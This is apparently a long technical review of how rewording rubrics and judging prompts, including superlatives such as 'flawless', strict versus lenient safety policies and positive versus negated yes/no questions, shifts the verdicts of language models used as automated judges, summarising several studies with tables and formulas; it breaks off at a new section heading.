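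Even this test did not isolate the swapped words, since the rewrite in the paper's worked example also turns "verified authorization" into "reasonable indication of authorization". On the other hand, the annotators found no change of meaning in 30% of the rewrites meant to change it, counting both this test and another that altered the policy's framing. Rewrites that failed to weaken the policy would make the measured effect smaller.

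### Equivalent rewrites as a control

As a control, Weng and colleagues rewrote the policy in three ways that should not change any verdict. The first changed the syntax, for example from active to passive. The second replaced words with synonyms of the same force, such as "is prohibited from" for "must not". The third moved exceptions from individual clauses to a section at the front. Annotators had to certify these rewrites unanimously.

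The excess flip rate again subtracts repeat noise from the rate of flips between wordings. To estimate the noise, the researchers ran the original policy three times on each record at temperature zero and compared the three pairs of verdicts. A record with the verdicts "unsafe", "unsafe" and "safe" has two disagreeing pairs out of three. The subtraction matters most for GPT-5.4-mini, which changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts under a typical rewrite but also changed 6.8% on identical repeats. Its excess flip rate averaged only 1.1% across the three equivalent rewrites.

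This method may subtract slightly too much. The paper defines a record's original verdict as the majority of its three runs, which varies less than a single run. Suppose a judge departs from its usual verdict on 5% of runs, whatever the wording. Two single runs then disagree 9.5% of the time, but a single run disagrees with a majority of three only about 5.7% of the time. If the paper compares a single run under the rewrite with that majority, the excess comes out at about −4 percentage points even though the true effect is zero. This could explain why several of the published rates are negative.

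The table gives the main results. Its first column of figures includes repeat noise, while the next three exclude it.

| Judge | Strict to lenient | "Must not" to "should avoid" | Equivalent rewrites, average | Most disruptive equivalent rewrite | Repeat noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | −2.5% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0% | 1.2% | −0.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
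| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 6.1% | 7.6% | 10.4% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 4.9% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 0.7% |

The paper's headline maximum for equivalent rewrites is 9.1%, which DeepSeek-V3.2 reached when the exceptions were moved to the front. Gemini 3 Flash reached a higher figure, 10.4%, under changed syntax, though it also often failed to return a readable verdict. The effect also appeared in clear cases, where human annotators had given a record the same label under a strict and a lenient protocol. On these records, the four smaller judges showed an average excess of 2.7% to 6.5%.

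In experiments by Weng and colleagues, switching from a strict to a lenient standard flipped more verdicts than rewrites that kept the meaning the same. For each smaller judge, the switch flipped three to twenty times as many verdicts as the most disruptive equivalent rewrite, after subtracting repeat noise. For GPT-5.6-sol, the one frontier-scale judge, the switch flipped 59% of verdicts, all in the intended direction, while no equivalent rewrite caused more flips than repeat noise. For this switch, the results contradict the paper's conclusion that judges respond about as strongly to meaningless changes as to meaningful ones and can't tell the two apart.

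The conclusion fits the smaller edit much better, because weakening "must not" to "should avoid" changed about as many verdicts as rewrites that kept the meaning. Moving an exception affected DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts more than weakening the verb did. Replacing "excellent" with "flawless" is closer in scale to this edit than to a new policy, so the stronger word's effect on a smaller judge could be hard to distinguish from the effect of any rewording.

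One of the paper's cases shows how a synonym can change a verdict. An agent had republished copyrighted health information from a public website, and both human labels for the record were "safe". DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed in all three runs under the original policy, but returned "unsafe" under the version with synonyms, on the grounds that the agent had not verified its right to use the text. The paper attributes this to the phrase "is prohibited from", which may have prompted a stricter reading. But these rewrites can change more than the verb. In the paper's worked example, "verified authorization" also becomes "confirmed consent". A lawyer might not accept these as the same thing, although the annotators certified such pairs as equivalent.

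The paper still rates GPT-5.6-sol as "fragile", mainly because 31% of its flips fell on clear records under equivalent rewrites. This figure does not account for repeat noise. About two thirds of the labelled records in such a sample were clear, and three of the five rewrites were equivalent, so about 40% of flips would fall in that category by chance. The 31% is therefore weak evidence that wording affected this judge.

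Text with no bearing on the standard can also make judges stricter. When Weng and colleagues added version numbers and audit timestamps to the policy, 2.5% to 10.5% of the smaller judges' verdicts flipped, and 35 of the 43 flips went from "safe" to "unsafe". Some of these verdicts would have flipped on a rerun anyway, but noise alone would probably not produce such a large majority in one direction. The researchers suggest that the judges treat official-looking text as a sign of strictness. A word like "flawless" might have a similar effect on top of its literal meaning, which would make a judge harsher even on essays far below the top score.

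### Essays under strict and lenient rubrics

The blog post *I ran over 1,000 API calls to find out how ChatGPT grades* describes a parent's small, informal test with real essay rubrics. Four OpenAI models scored one strong essay and one borderline essay out of 10, with 20 runs for each combination of model, essay and rubric. The strong essay got 10 almost every time with no rubric, a simple rubric or a lenient one. Under the strict rubric, two GPT-5.2 models consistently gave it 8 and never 10. The borderline essay's score differed by up to 2.75 points between rubrics.

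The strict rubric adds explicit rules, although the post says that it and the lenient rubric "differ only in word choice". Under one rule, a 4, the highest score on two of the three criteria, should be unusual, and most strong responses deserve a 3. The third criterion has a maximum of 2, so a strong essay marked by this rule gets 3 + 3 + 2 = 8, which is the score the GPT-5.2 models gave. Another rule caps the spelling and grammar score at 1 if the essay contains comma splices, and the GPT-5.2 reasoning model applied it to the borderline essay on every run. The models were following instructions about how often to give a score and what to deduct for, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of superlatives alone.

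The strict rubric also reserved a 4 for "exceptional and original" work, but this wording didn't stop a padded essay from getting the top score. The parent had an AI rewrite the borderline essay with pompous vocabulary, an invented citation and phrases copied from the rubric. In one comparison, the strict rubric lowered the honest version from 8.40 to 6.15, while the padded version kept its 10. A demanding description of the top level can therefore lower the scores of ordinary work without lowering the score of an essay that imitates the description. The test used only two original essays, though, and scoring them repeatedly measures a model's consistency, so it can't show how common this is across students' writing.

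The smallest model, GPT-4o-mini, lowered its scores by about a point under the strict rubric, while the larger models' scores moved by two or more. *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific* (Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, 2026), a more careful study, also found that models differ in which instructions affect them. It had three models mark 153 psychology essays from three British universities under 27 prompts each. The prompts varied how detailed the criteria were, whether the model was told how marks were usually distributed, and how it should arrive at a score, but none asked for stricter or more lenient marking.

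Corsi and colleagues measured how much of the variation in each model's error came from each of these factors. The detail of the criteria explained 57% for Gemini 3 Flash but had no significant effect for GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. For GPT-5.4, only the scoring method had a significant effect (35%). For Claude Opus 4.6, both the scoring method (32%) and the information about marks (24%) did. These percentages are rough because each model was tested with only 27 prompts, and the plausible range for Gemini's 57% is 29% to 78%. If single words follow the same pattern, a superlative in the criteria would affect Gemini's marks more than GPT's, but Corsi and colleagues did not test this.

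The differences between prompts were large enough to matter. At one university, the best combination of model and prompt had a typical error of 5.8 marks out of 100, and the worst had 10.9. The worst combination was less accurate than giving every essay the average mark, which would have produced an error of 7.0. These figures measure the size of the errors but not their direction, so they don't show which prompts were harsher.

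One of the instructions about marks told the model that about 25% of essays in the cohort receive a First, the highest class of mark. A percentage like this could replace superlatives such as "exceptional", which imply that the top grade should be rare but don't specify how rare. Among the three models, only Claude Opus 4.6's error depended significantly on this kind of information.

Asking a judge to be strict seems to matter least when a question has a known right answer. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models that saw a question, its correct answer and another model's solution, then judged the solution correct or incorrect. The researchers gave the best of these judges six personas, including "Strict" and "Lenient", and accuracy varied by at most 0.55%. A strict persona could make a judge harsher without changing its accuracy if it turned equal numbers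 of right and wrong "correct" verdicts into "incorrect". More likely, a judge that can compare two answers has little room to be strict. An essay marker has no correct answer to compare against when deciding whether an essay is "exceptionally novel", so this result probably doesn't extend to essays.

### How large the response should be

In nearly all of these experiments where the direction of the change is known, stricter instructions lowered scores and more lenient ones raised them. It is harder to establish whether the scores moved by the right amount, because someone has to decide how many should change.

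The human labels on the safety records provide a rough test of whether judges treat strictness as the annotators did. Each record has two labels, one given under a strict protocol and one under a lenient protocol. In the strict-to-lenient test, the labels matched for 150 of the 200 records and differed for the other 50. A judge that treated strictness as the annotators did would change its verdicts only on those 50. The four smaller judges in Weng and colleagues' study changed 30% to 68% of their verdicts where the human labels matched and 34% to 78% where they differed. Claude Haiku 4.5's rates were nearly the same, at 31% and 34%.

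The annotators did not use the same two policies as the judges. If the policies differ more than the human protocols do, some of the extra flips are correct. But this can't explain why judges given the same two policies flipped at such different rates. On the records with matching labels, DeepSeek-V3.2 flipped 68% of its verdicts and Gemini 3 Flash flipped 30%. The rate also varied for a single judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 32% of verdicts in the original test, 24% when the researchers repeated it later, and 45% with a second pair of policies that covered a different list of risks.

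Judges also differ in how they apply the same absolute wording. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, used a rubric for factual accuracy whose top level is "Entirely accurate". Jev, a model that chooses among fixed answers without writing any text, gave this level to 12 of 118 answers. Perplexity's Decider, a model of the same type, gave it to 70 of 117, and human raters gave it to 50 of 120. These figures show that one judge's top-score rate under an absolute description is a poor guide to another's, but without a second version of the rubric, they can't show how the word "entirely" affected the scores.

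A stricter standard can also penalise ordinary flaws more heavily than intended. In *LegalScope* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning, scores under the first rubric crowded at the top. A stricter regrade fixed this but penalised ordinary omissions too heavily. A third rubric kept a high standard for a 4 but no longer treated an ordinary omission as a failure to answer. Several rules changed at once, so the excess severity can't be traced to any particular word.

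Adding "flawless" to a rubric should therefore make most judges give fewer top scores, if it affects them at all. The drop could be too small to distinguish from the effect of any other edit, or nearly every top score could disappear if the rubric also contains a rule such as "a 4 should be unusual".

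## Experiments that reword the rubric but keep its meaning

Any edit to a judge's instructions can change some scores, so anyone testing the effect of "flawless" has to know how many scores an ordinary edit would change. Researchers measure this by having a judge score the same items under two instructions that are worded differently but, in their view, set the same standard. Tests with certified rewrites of safety policies used this design, and other studies apply it to rubrics, rating scales and comparisons.

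### "Completely logical" and "flawless reasoning"

In one of these experiments, the paraphrased rubric contains a superlative. *RULERS* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of scoring texts with GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, on four collections that people had already scored. Two contain essays, one contains summaries, and one, WebNLG, contains short texts generated from data. The paper tested each method with the original rubric, a version in reverse order and a paraphrase.

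Hong and colleagues illustrate the paraphrase with a rubric for clarity. The original gives a 5 to an explanation that is "crystal clear and completely logical", while the paraphrase gives it to writing with "distinct clarity and flawless reasoning". Both rule out faulty logic, so they are closer in meaning than "excellent" and "flawless", but they aren't quite equivalent. A completely logical argument can start from a false premise, which many readers would call a flaw in the reasoning, and "distinct clarity" sounds weaker than "crystal clear". The paraphrase may therefore make the standard for a 5 stricter on reasoning and looser on clarity.

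The middle of the scale changes more. An essay scored 3 can have "some confusing parts" in the original but only "minor ambiguities" in the paraphrase. An essay with two confusing paragraphs fits the first description but not the second, so a judge that lowered its score to 2 would be following the rubric.

Hong and colleagues compared the judge's agreement with human scores under each version of the rubric. They used quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and penalises large misses more than small ones. Agreement tended to shift more for methods that rely directly on the raw rubric. It was steadier for a method that scores each trait separately and then rescales the result, and steadier still for RULERS, which Hong and colleagues propose. The methods differed less on WebNLG, where the rubric is short and simple.

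Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing "flawless", but it can't show whether the word made 5s rarer, because the paraphrase changed the wording of every level at once and agreement with humans doesn't indicate whether scores rose or fell.

### Fixing the rubric in advance

RULERS keeps the judge from reinterpreting the rubric for every essay. Before scoring starts, a language model converts the rubric into a checklist, which then stays the same for all essays. The judge marks each checklist item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and copies out passages as evidence. A program confirms that the passages occur in the essay and calculates a score from 1 to $S$ for each trait:

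$$s = \text{round}\big(1 + (S-1)\,\mu\big),$$

where $\mu$ is the average mark divided by 2. If too few passages pass the check, the program caps the score so that the essay can't reach the high levels.

Suppose a trait has five checklist items and a five-point scale. An essay that earns four 2s and one 1 has $\mu = 0.9$, which gives 4.6 and rounds to 5. It gets the top score even though it meets one item only partly, and even if the original rubric reserved a 5 for "flawless" work, because the formula now sets the cut-off. The superlative can still have an effect, because the model that writes the checklist may turn "flawless reasoning" into a more demanding item than "completely logical". The same item then applies to every essay, so the scores are consistent but not necessarily right. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a vague rubric can produce an equally vague checklist.

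The last step adjusts the distribution of scores, using a sample of texts with human scores. A regression combines the trait scores into a single number $z$, and the method then assigns the human score that has the same rank:

$$g(z) = F_{\text{human}}^{-1}\big(F_{\text{model}}(z)\big),$$

where each $F$ gives the share of texts at or below a value. If people gave the top score to 10% of the sample, the 10% with the highest $z$ get it too. Suppose "flawless" had made a judge uniformly harsher. Fitting this step again under the new wording would cancel the shift. It would equally cancel a deliberate tightening of the standard, unless the people who scored the sample had also applied the tighter standard.

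With 200 human-scored texts for the adjustment, RULERS reached a kappa of 0.71 on argumentative essays and 0.53 on essays by learners of English. The same model reached 0.54 and 0.34 when asked directly for a score and given the same adjustment, so the adjustment alone doesn't explain the gain. RULERS led by less on WebNLG (0.61 against 0.56), and its lead on summaries (0.40 against 0.37) was within the margin of error.

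Hong and colleagues also removed one part of the method at a time. Without the fixed checklist, kappa fell by 0.02 to 0.07, depending on the collection, and without the final adjustment it fell by 0.04 to 0.11. Most of these drops are within the margin of error, though kappa fell in every case.

### Rewording everything except the labels

JudgeSense, the benchmark by Bellibatlu and colleagues, measures the effect of rewording. In it, 25 judges assessed 880 items from existing collections with human labels. Each item is paired with two of five instructions for its task, and the sensitivity score is the share of items on which a judge gives the same verdict under both. Subtracting the judge's agreement on identical repeats from this score removes the effect of random variation, so a negative result means that the rewording itself reduced agreement.

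| Task | Verdict | Items | Agreement lost to rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 250 | 18.1 points |
| Accuracy of a statement | yes or no | 250 | 5.7 points |
| Better of two responses | A or B | 130 | 4.5 points |
| More relevant of two passages | A or B | 250 | 3.4 points |

The losses are averages over the judges that agreed with themselves at least 90% of the time on the task. Bellibatlu and colleagues treat two points as the smallest loss that matters in practice. Several judges come from the same developer and probably share weaknesses. When the analysis accounts for this, only the losses on coherence and accuracy are clearly above two points.

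All five coherence instructions define 1 as "incoherent" and 5 as "very coherent". They differ only in the surrounding request, such as "Rate the coherence of this text" or "what score does this text deserve?" The average judge still lost 18 points of agreement. If an experimenter replaced "very coherent" with "flawlessly coherent" and found the same loss, the superlative would have had no more effect than ordinary rewording. Each judge would need its own comparison, because the loss ranged from 6 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 33 for Llama 3.1 8B.

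Nobody independently checked that the forty pairs of instructions in JudgeSense are equivalent. This is less of a concern than usual for coherence, because the paired instructions use the same labels at both ends of the scale. The benchmark also leaves out questions that ask about errors instead of accuracy, because they reverse the meaning of "yes".

Coherence was the least stable task partly because its five-point scale has four boundaries between scores, while a yes/no verdict has one. Suppose a judge's impressions are spread evenly over the five levels, and a new wording makes the judge harsher by a tenth of a level. At each boundary, 2% of the summaries drop to the level below, so 8% change score, compared with 2% if there were only one boundary.

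Bellibatlu and colleagues checked this by counting 4 and 5 as "high" and 1 to 3 as "low". The loss shrank by 59%, from 18.1 points to 7.4. The example implies a 75% reduction, but summaries aren't spread evenly across the scores, and many may lie near the boundary between 3 and 4. The remaining loss was still about 1.3 times the loss on accuracy. Most changes on the full scale were also small, usually a single point.

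However, a yes/no rubric isn't necessarily less sensitive to wording. New wording can make a judge less confident in a "yes" without changing the verdict, so replacing a five-point scale with the question "is the argument flawless?" could hide the effect of the wording without preventing it.

A formula shows how far the JudgeSense measure understates the effect of wording on a noisy judge. If a judge gives score $k$ to an item with probability $p_k$ under one wording and $q_k$ under the other, the expected result is

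$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2.$$

Suppose a judge gives an essay a 5 on 90% of runs when the rubric says "excellent" and on 70% when it says "flawless", and a 4 on all other runs. Two runs with the same wording agree 70% of the time, averaged over the two wordings, and two runs with different wordings agree 66% of the time. The chance of a top score falls by 20 percentage points, but agreement falls by only 4. If the judge always gave the same score under the same wording, and the change in wording moved a fifth of all essays from 5 to 4, agreement would fall by the full 20 points. Studies of superlatives should therefore compare top-score rates directly.

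### Five versions of one prompt

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) found unstable verdicts across a wider range of tasks. They used five models as judges on 12 datasets, testing each original judging prompt and four other versions written by Claude 3 Opus.

Human reviewers confirmed that each paraphrase kept the intended task. A program that compares the meaning of sentences gave the versions an average similarity score of 0.93 out of 1, although two versions typically shared only 38% of their distinct words. Three annotators then rated whether each pair of prompts asked for the same task, and their ratings averaged 76 out of 100.

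That is high, but a paraphrase could still change the standard. One prompt uses the word "understandable", and its paraphrase uses "clear and easy to comprehend". A dense technical explanation could meet the first description and fail the second.

Subasic and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Five runs of an identical prompt gave 0.89. Across the five versions of the prompt, the average was 0.40, ranging from 0.26 for the overall quality of a dialogue to 0.69 for whether an answer follows from the evidence supplied. Their headline figure of 0.24 is lower than the average for any task in their main table, so 0.40 is probably a better guide to the effect of rewording when the model stays the same.

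Results were generally more stable on tasks with concrete criteria than on open-ended ones. If the same is true of rubrics, rewording should change verdicts on "exceptionally novel" more than verdicts on "contains no factual errors".

People seem to be more consistent than the models. Ten freelance annotators used the same prompt versions on 650 items and had a kappa of 0.80. In two earlier studies that Subasic and colleagues cite, paraphrased guidelines lowered human agreement by about 0.1, while the judges' agreement fell by about 0.5. The comparison somewhat favors the humans, though, because annotators could see the same item again under another version, but never twice in a row, and might have remembered their first answer. Subasic and colleagues also rescaled the human figures to run from 0 to 1. Kappa can be negative, so if they didn't rescale the models' figures in the same way, the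 gap is smaller than it looks.

### When rankings change

Rewording can also change which model a judge ranks first. Subasic and colleagues had a judge score four models under each version of the prompt. On SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension test, rank positions changed in 43% of comparisons between versions, with GPT-4o ranging from first to third and Qwen3.6-Plus from first to fourth. The ranking never changed on one set of everyday dialogues.

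If the rewording had shifted every model's score equally, the rankings would have stayed the same, so where they changed, it must have affected some models more than others. These differences may have been small, because each ranking came from 100 items per task and a few changed verdicts can reorder models of nearly equal quality. Some verdicts can also change between repeated runs with the same wording.

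A smaller test shows a similar problem with pairwise choices. Yagubyan gave two OpenAI judges ten questions under two prompts, with 20 runs for each combination. The preferred answer changed between prompts in 5 of the 20 judge-question pairs, though with so few pairs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 47%. Random variation between runs probably doesn't explain all five changes. In the same study, a majority of 20 runs matched the 50-run verdict about 97% of the time, which suggests that two sets of 20 runs with the same prompt would disagree for about one pair in 20. However, the second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so the prompts differed in more than wording.

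### Averaging over several wordings

If no single wording is reliable, researchers can average a judge's scores over several. Subasic and colleagues tested this on three datasets with human scores. The original prompts produced scores that correlated with the human scores at .42, .47 and .49, and the best paraphrase improved on these correlations by at most .02. Averaging the scores from all five versions raised the correlations to .54, .55 and .54.

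Using a score only when more than half of the versions agreed on it raised the correlations further, to .63, .62 and .55. But this rule leaves some items without a score, including 41% of those on numeric scales. These are probably the harder items, so part of the improvement comes from leaving them out.

Collecting more verdicts may help even when the wording stays the same, and Subasic and colleagues did not compare their method with five runs of one prompt. At the near-zero temperature they used, repeating a prompt gave the same verdict about 90% of the time, so repetition could not have added much, though it might have at a higher temperature.

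Running five prompts also takes five times as many calls as running one. Subasic and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to predict when the first verdict would match the majority, and calculated that stopping early on those items cuts the average from five calls to two. The calculation assumes that the classifier stops 69% of all items after one call. But the 69% applies to items whose first verdict matches the majority, and only 44% of items on numeric scales do. The classifier also wrongly stops 15% of the other items. Counting both groups, the average is about three calls.

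Averaging scores across paraphrases won't remove the effect of a superlative that appears in every version. If all five paraphrases require "flawless" work for the top score, any harshness from that word stays in the average. If some versions use "excellent" instead, the average mixes two standards and doesn't correspond to either.

### Is the sensitivity an artefact?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. They gave seven language models questions from six benchmarks, each under 12 prompt templates. Rigid scoring methods often marked a correct answer wrong because the model had phrased it unexpectedly. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates with rigid scoring, with a standard deviation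 of 28 percentage points. When an automated judge compared the answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to half a percentage point.

The rankings of four open models also became more consistent, with the average rank correlation between pairs of templates rising from .30 to .92. A rule-based method for mathematics that recognises equivalent expressions was about as stable as the automated judge. This supports the argument that rigid scoring caused the instability.

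But Hua and colleagues reworded the questions to the models under test and left the judge's own instructions alone. Their result shows that a judge with a fixed prompt can handle differences in how other models phrase their answers, but not that it would give the same verdicts if its own prompt changed. Their judge was also given the correct answer, which a judge marking essays is not.

A version of the objection applies to judges. If a new wording leads a judge to reply in a form the software can't read, the study may record a changed verdict when only the format has changed. JudgeSense counts unreadable replies as disagreement, and on the relevance task more than a fifth of one Claude model's replies were unreadable. But on coherence, no judge had more than 0.8% unreadable replies, so they can't explain the 18-point loss there. The width of the scale, which is a real feature of any five-level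 rubric, explains much more of it.

### From instability to direction

These experiments show that wording affects automated judges, but not that superlatives raise or lower scores. They measure whether verdicts match, whether verdicts agree with human scores, or whether rankings hold, and none of these measures shows whether a judge has become harsher or more generous.

Subasic and colleagues suggest a reason why extra words might make judges stricter. People usually assume that a speaker has a reason for adding a word, so a request for a response that is "clear and easy to comprehend" implies that being understandable isn't enough. A model trained on human language may pick up that implication. By the same reasoning, a judge might interpret "flawless" as requiring more than "has no errors" and give fewer top scores, even in a rubric where both phrases set the same literal standard.

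Subasic and colleagues looked for features of the prompts, such as formality or the role given to the judge, that made different models agree more, and found none that did so consistently. They did not test whether superlative wording biases scores. The published verdicts from JudgeSense would allow a partial test, because they include each judge's score for the same summary under two wordings. One could check whether asking what score a text "deserves" produces lower ratings than asking the judge to rate it. Testing a superlative would take new runs, since "very coherent" is the top label in every version.

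## Asking for merits or for faults: positive, negative and yes/no wording

Unlike a five-point scale, a yes/no criterion has an exact opposite. Answering "yes" to "Is this essay flawless?" claims that faults are absent, even though the question sounds as if it asks about a merit. The opposite question is "Does this essay contain any flaw?" A judge that gives the same answer to both questions contradicts itself. Most rewording experiments show only that verdicts change, but asking both questions also shows whether a judge tends to answer "yes" or "no" regardless of the wording, and therefore which phrasing makes it harsher.

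### "Is this flawless?" and "Does this contain any flaw?"

Asking whether an essay has any flaw and asking whether it is flawless concern the same fact, but a "yes" to the second question takes more work to justify. The judge has to check the whole essay and find nothing wrong, whereas a single typing error is enough to justify a "yes" to the first.

| "Is it flawless?" | "Does it contain any flaw?" | Result |
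|---|---|---|
| yes | no | consistent: the essay passes |
| no | yes | consistent: the essay fails |
| yes | yes | contradiction: it passes only if the rubric says "flawless" |
| no | no | contradiction: it passes only if the rubric says "any flaw" |

Suppose a judge calls 12 of 100 essays flawless but finds a flaw in only 72. Then 12 essays pass under the first question and 28 under the second. A consistent judge would answer "yes" exactly 100 times across the 200 questions, while this one did so 84 times. If $a$ is the share of "yes" answers across both questions minus one half, then

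$$\text{pass rate under "flawless"} - \text{pass rate under "any flaw"} = 2a.$$

Here $a$ is 0.42 − 0.50, or −8 percentage points, and the pass rates differ by 16 points. A judge that leans towards "no" is harsher when the rubric says "flawless" than when it says "any flaw", and the reverse is true of a judge that leans towards "yes". The calculation doesn't show which pass rate is more accurate.

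It also assumes that "flaw" means the same in both questions. "Flawless" can be read loosely as warm praise, but "any flaw" has no such loose reading, so a judge could call an essay flawless and still point out a typing error when asked whether it has any flaw. That contradiction would come from the superlative, not from a preference for "yes".

### Fourteen judges, asked both ways

Researchers have tested judges for this kind of contradiction, though not with the word "flawless". *Aligning with Logic* (2024) defined negation invariance as the share of comparisons in which a model reverses its choice when the question is reversed. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to 14 judges and four tasks. The judges decided whether an answer was truthful, a text was toxic, a sentence was grammatical, or a response gave usable help towards a prohibited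 goal, such as writing a phishing email. The last task had 300 items and the others had 1,000 each.

In separate prompts, every judge answered whether each item had a property ("Is the TEXT grammatically correct?") and whether it lacked that property ("Is the TEXT grammatically incorrect?"). The judge had to think step by step and give a one-sentence reason before answering "yes" or "no".

Hwang and colleagues define inconsistency as the share of items that get the same answer to both questions. If $p_{yy}$ is the share with two "yes" answers and $p_{nn}$ the share with two "no" answers, inconsistency is $p_{yy} + p_{nn}$. They define acquiescence as the overall share of "yes" answers minus one half, which is the $a$ above and works out as

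$$a = \frac{p_{yy} - p_{nn}}{2}.$$

The table shows seven of the 14 judges. Its last two columns are calculated from the published figures using this formula. They weight each task by its number of items, while the average inconsistency weights all four tasks equally, so the columns don't add up exactly.

| Judge | Average inconsistency | Acquiescence (points) | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
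| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 66.3% | +0.2 | 32% | 32% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 7.9% | +2.4 | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 59.5% | −18.2 | 11% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.0% | +2.2 | 5.3% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | −0.6 | 3.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.7% | −0.8 | 1.9% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.8% | −1.4 | 1.0% | 3.7% |

GPT-5-mini was the most consistent judge, with an inconsistency rate of 5.69%. Two of the smallest models exceeded 50%, the rate expected from random answers, so they tended to give the same answer whether the question was worded positively or negatively. LLaMA 3.2 1B did so for 92% of the sentences in the grammar task. Larger models were usually more consistent, but Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 71% of the toxicity items, compared with 6% for the 7B version.

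All four LLaMA models leaned towards "yes" and all four OpenAI models towards "no", while the Qwen models were mixed. Doubling a model's acquiescence figure gives the effect of the wording on how often it finds a property. GPT-5 found a property in 2.8 percentage points fewer items when the question named the property than when it named the opposite, and LLaMA 3.3 70B found it in 4.8 points more. If these leanings carried over to "flawless", GPT-5 would pass slightly fewer essays under that word than under "any flaw", LLaMA 3.3 70B would pass slightly more, and the gap for Qwen 2.5 3B would be 36 points.

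They may not carry over, because the answers also depended on the task. After subtracting each model's general leaning, Hwang and colleagues found that grammar and toxicity questions drew about three points more "yes" answers, and the other two tasks about three points fewer. Grammatical correctness is the property most like flawlessness, because both mean having no errors. A similar effect for "flawless" would push judges towards "yes", and in the OpenAI models it could outweigh the small leaning towards "no".

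Some contradictions involve a judgement of degree. One response described a video game that glorifies violence against civilians. GPT-5 answered "yes" when asked whether the response gave concrete guidance, citing its specific design elements. It also answered "yes" when asked whether the response avoided such guidance, because the description was only generic. In another case, about stealing from a charity, GPT-5 answered "no" to both questions. A judge that requires clear evidence before it says "yes" will answer "no" to both questions about borderline items. It could similarly answer "no" when asked whether an essay with one debatable comma is "flawless" and "no" when asked whether the essay "contains a flaw".

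Random variation explains little of the inconsistency, at least for GPT-5-mini. When Hwang and colleagues ran the model three times on identical prompts, its answers disagreed on 0.8% of items. They did not compare the reversed questions with ordinary paraphrases, which also change verdicts, so some of the 5.69% inconsistency may come from rewording in general rather than from negation. They also say that their design covers only negation. The experiment shows how judges handle the logical form of a question such as "Is this flawless?", but it does not test the effect of the word "flawless" because none of its questions contains a superlative.

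### A preference for "yes" or for "no"

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate that acquiescence, the tendency to agree regardless of content, has an effect of around 10% in surveys of people. Some studies of automated judges suggest a similar tendency. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), judges checked feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high school students. They recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback, a pattern the paper calls agreeableness bias. But the judges were not asked the reversed question, so they may simply have been unable to spot the errors.

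Braun reached the opposite conclusion, that models prefer "no". Five models answered questions about legal texts, worded in several ways. In English, when the question "Is this clause valid?" replaced a choice between two options, such as "valid" and "void", models answered "no" 31% to 203% more often than they had chosen "void". Four of the five also answered "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" more often than they had chosen "void". But a "no" to that question means that the clause is valid, so those answers should be compared with choices of "valid". GPT-4o chose the first option, such as "valid", 2,129 times but answered "no" to the "disagree" question only 1,476 times, fewer than its earlier choices implied.

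Pairing the "agree" and "disagree" questions avoids this problem, since a consistent model says "yes" to exactly one of them, or 50% of the time. On Braun's English counts, GPT-4o answered "yes" 49% of the time across the two questions, and the other four models 60% to 65% of the time. These figures suggest acquiescence in the four open models and almost none in GPT-4o. The surplus of "no" answers to the plain question may have a different cause. In the original choice, the option that later became "yes" always came first, and models may favour the first option.

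Trouble with negation is only part of the explanation. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) compared 56 models' answers to personality statements that point towards a trait and to reversed statements, which point away from it. The two sets gave different profiles, even on questionnaires whose reversed statements rarely contain a "not". A criterion such as "the essay is flawed" could therefore draw too many "yes" answers even though it contains no negation.

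A judge can also rarely give the top score because it tends to answer "no", regardless of its standards. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, separated this tendency from a model's real standard by asking whether using a tool in a given situation was "a wise choice" and then whether it was "a mistake". If the model's real cut-off is $\tau$ and its preference for "no" is $b$, the first question gives an apparent cut-off of $\tau + b$ and the second gives $\tau - b$, so their average is $\tau$. In four of the 16 models tested this way, the preference for "no" accounted for nearly all of the apparent caution. The other twelve were still cautious after it was removed. The models were deciding whether to act, not grading, but the same calculation would work for a judge asked whether a piece of work is "flawless" and then whether it has "any flaw".

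A question that presupposes its answer can bias the response more strongly. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) asked nine open models about fixed legal, financial and medical cases. In multiple-choice form, accuracy was 55% to 62% with a neutral question, 70% to 90% when the question named the right answer, and 48% to 62% when it named a wrong one. Average accuracy on the yes/no questions was 52% to 61%, and no model answered every version of even one case correctly. That is a strict test, because each case had more than 50 versions, and a model that was right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would still fail on over 40% of cases. The models were answering questions without reasoning first rather than judging work, but it would still be risky to phrase a criterion as "This essay is flawless, correct?"

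### Telling a judge to look for faults

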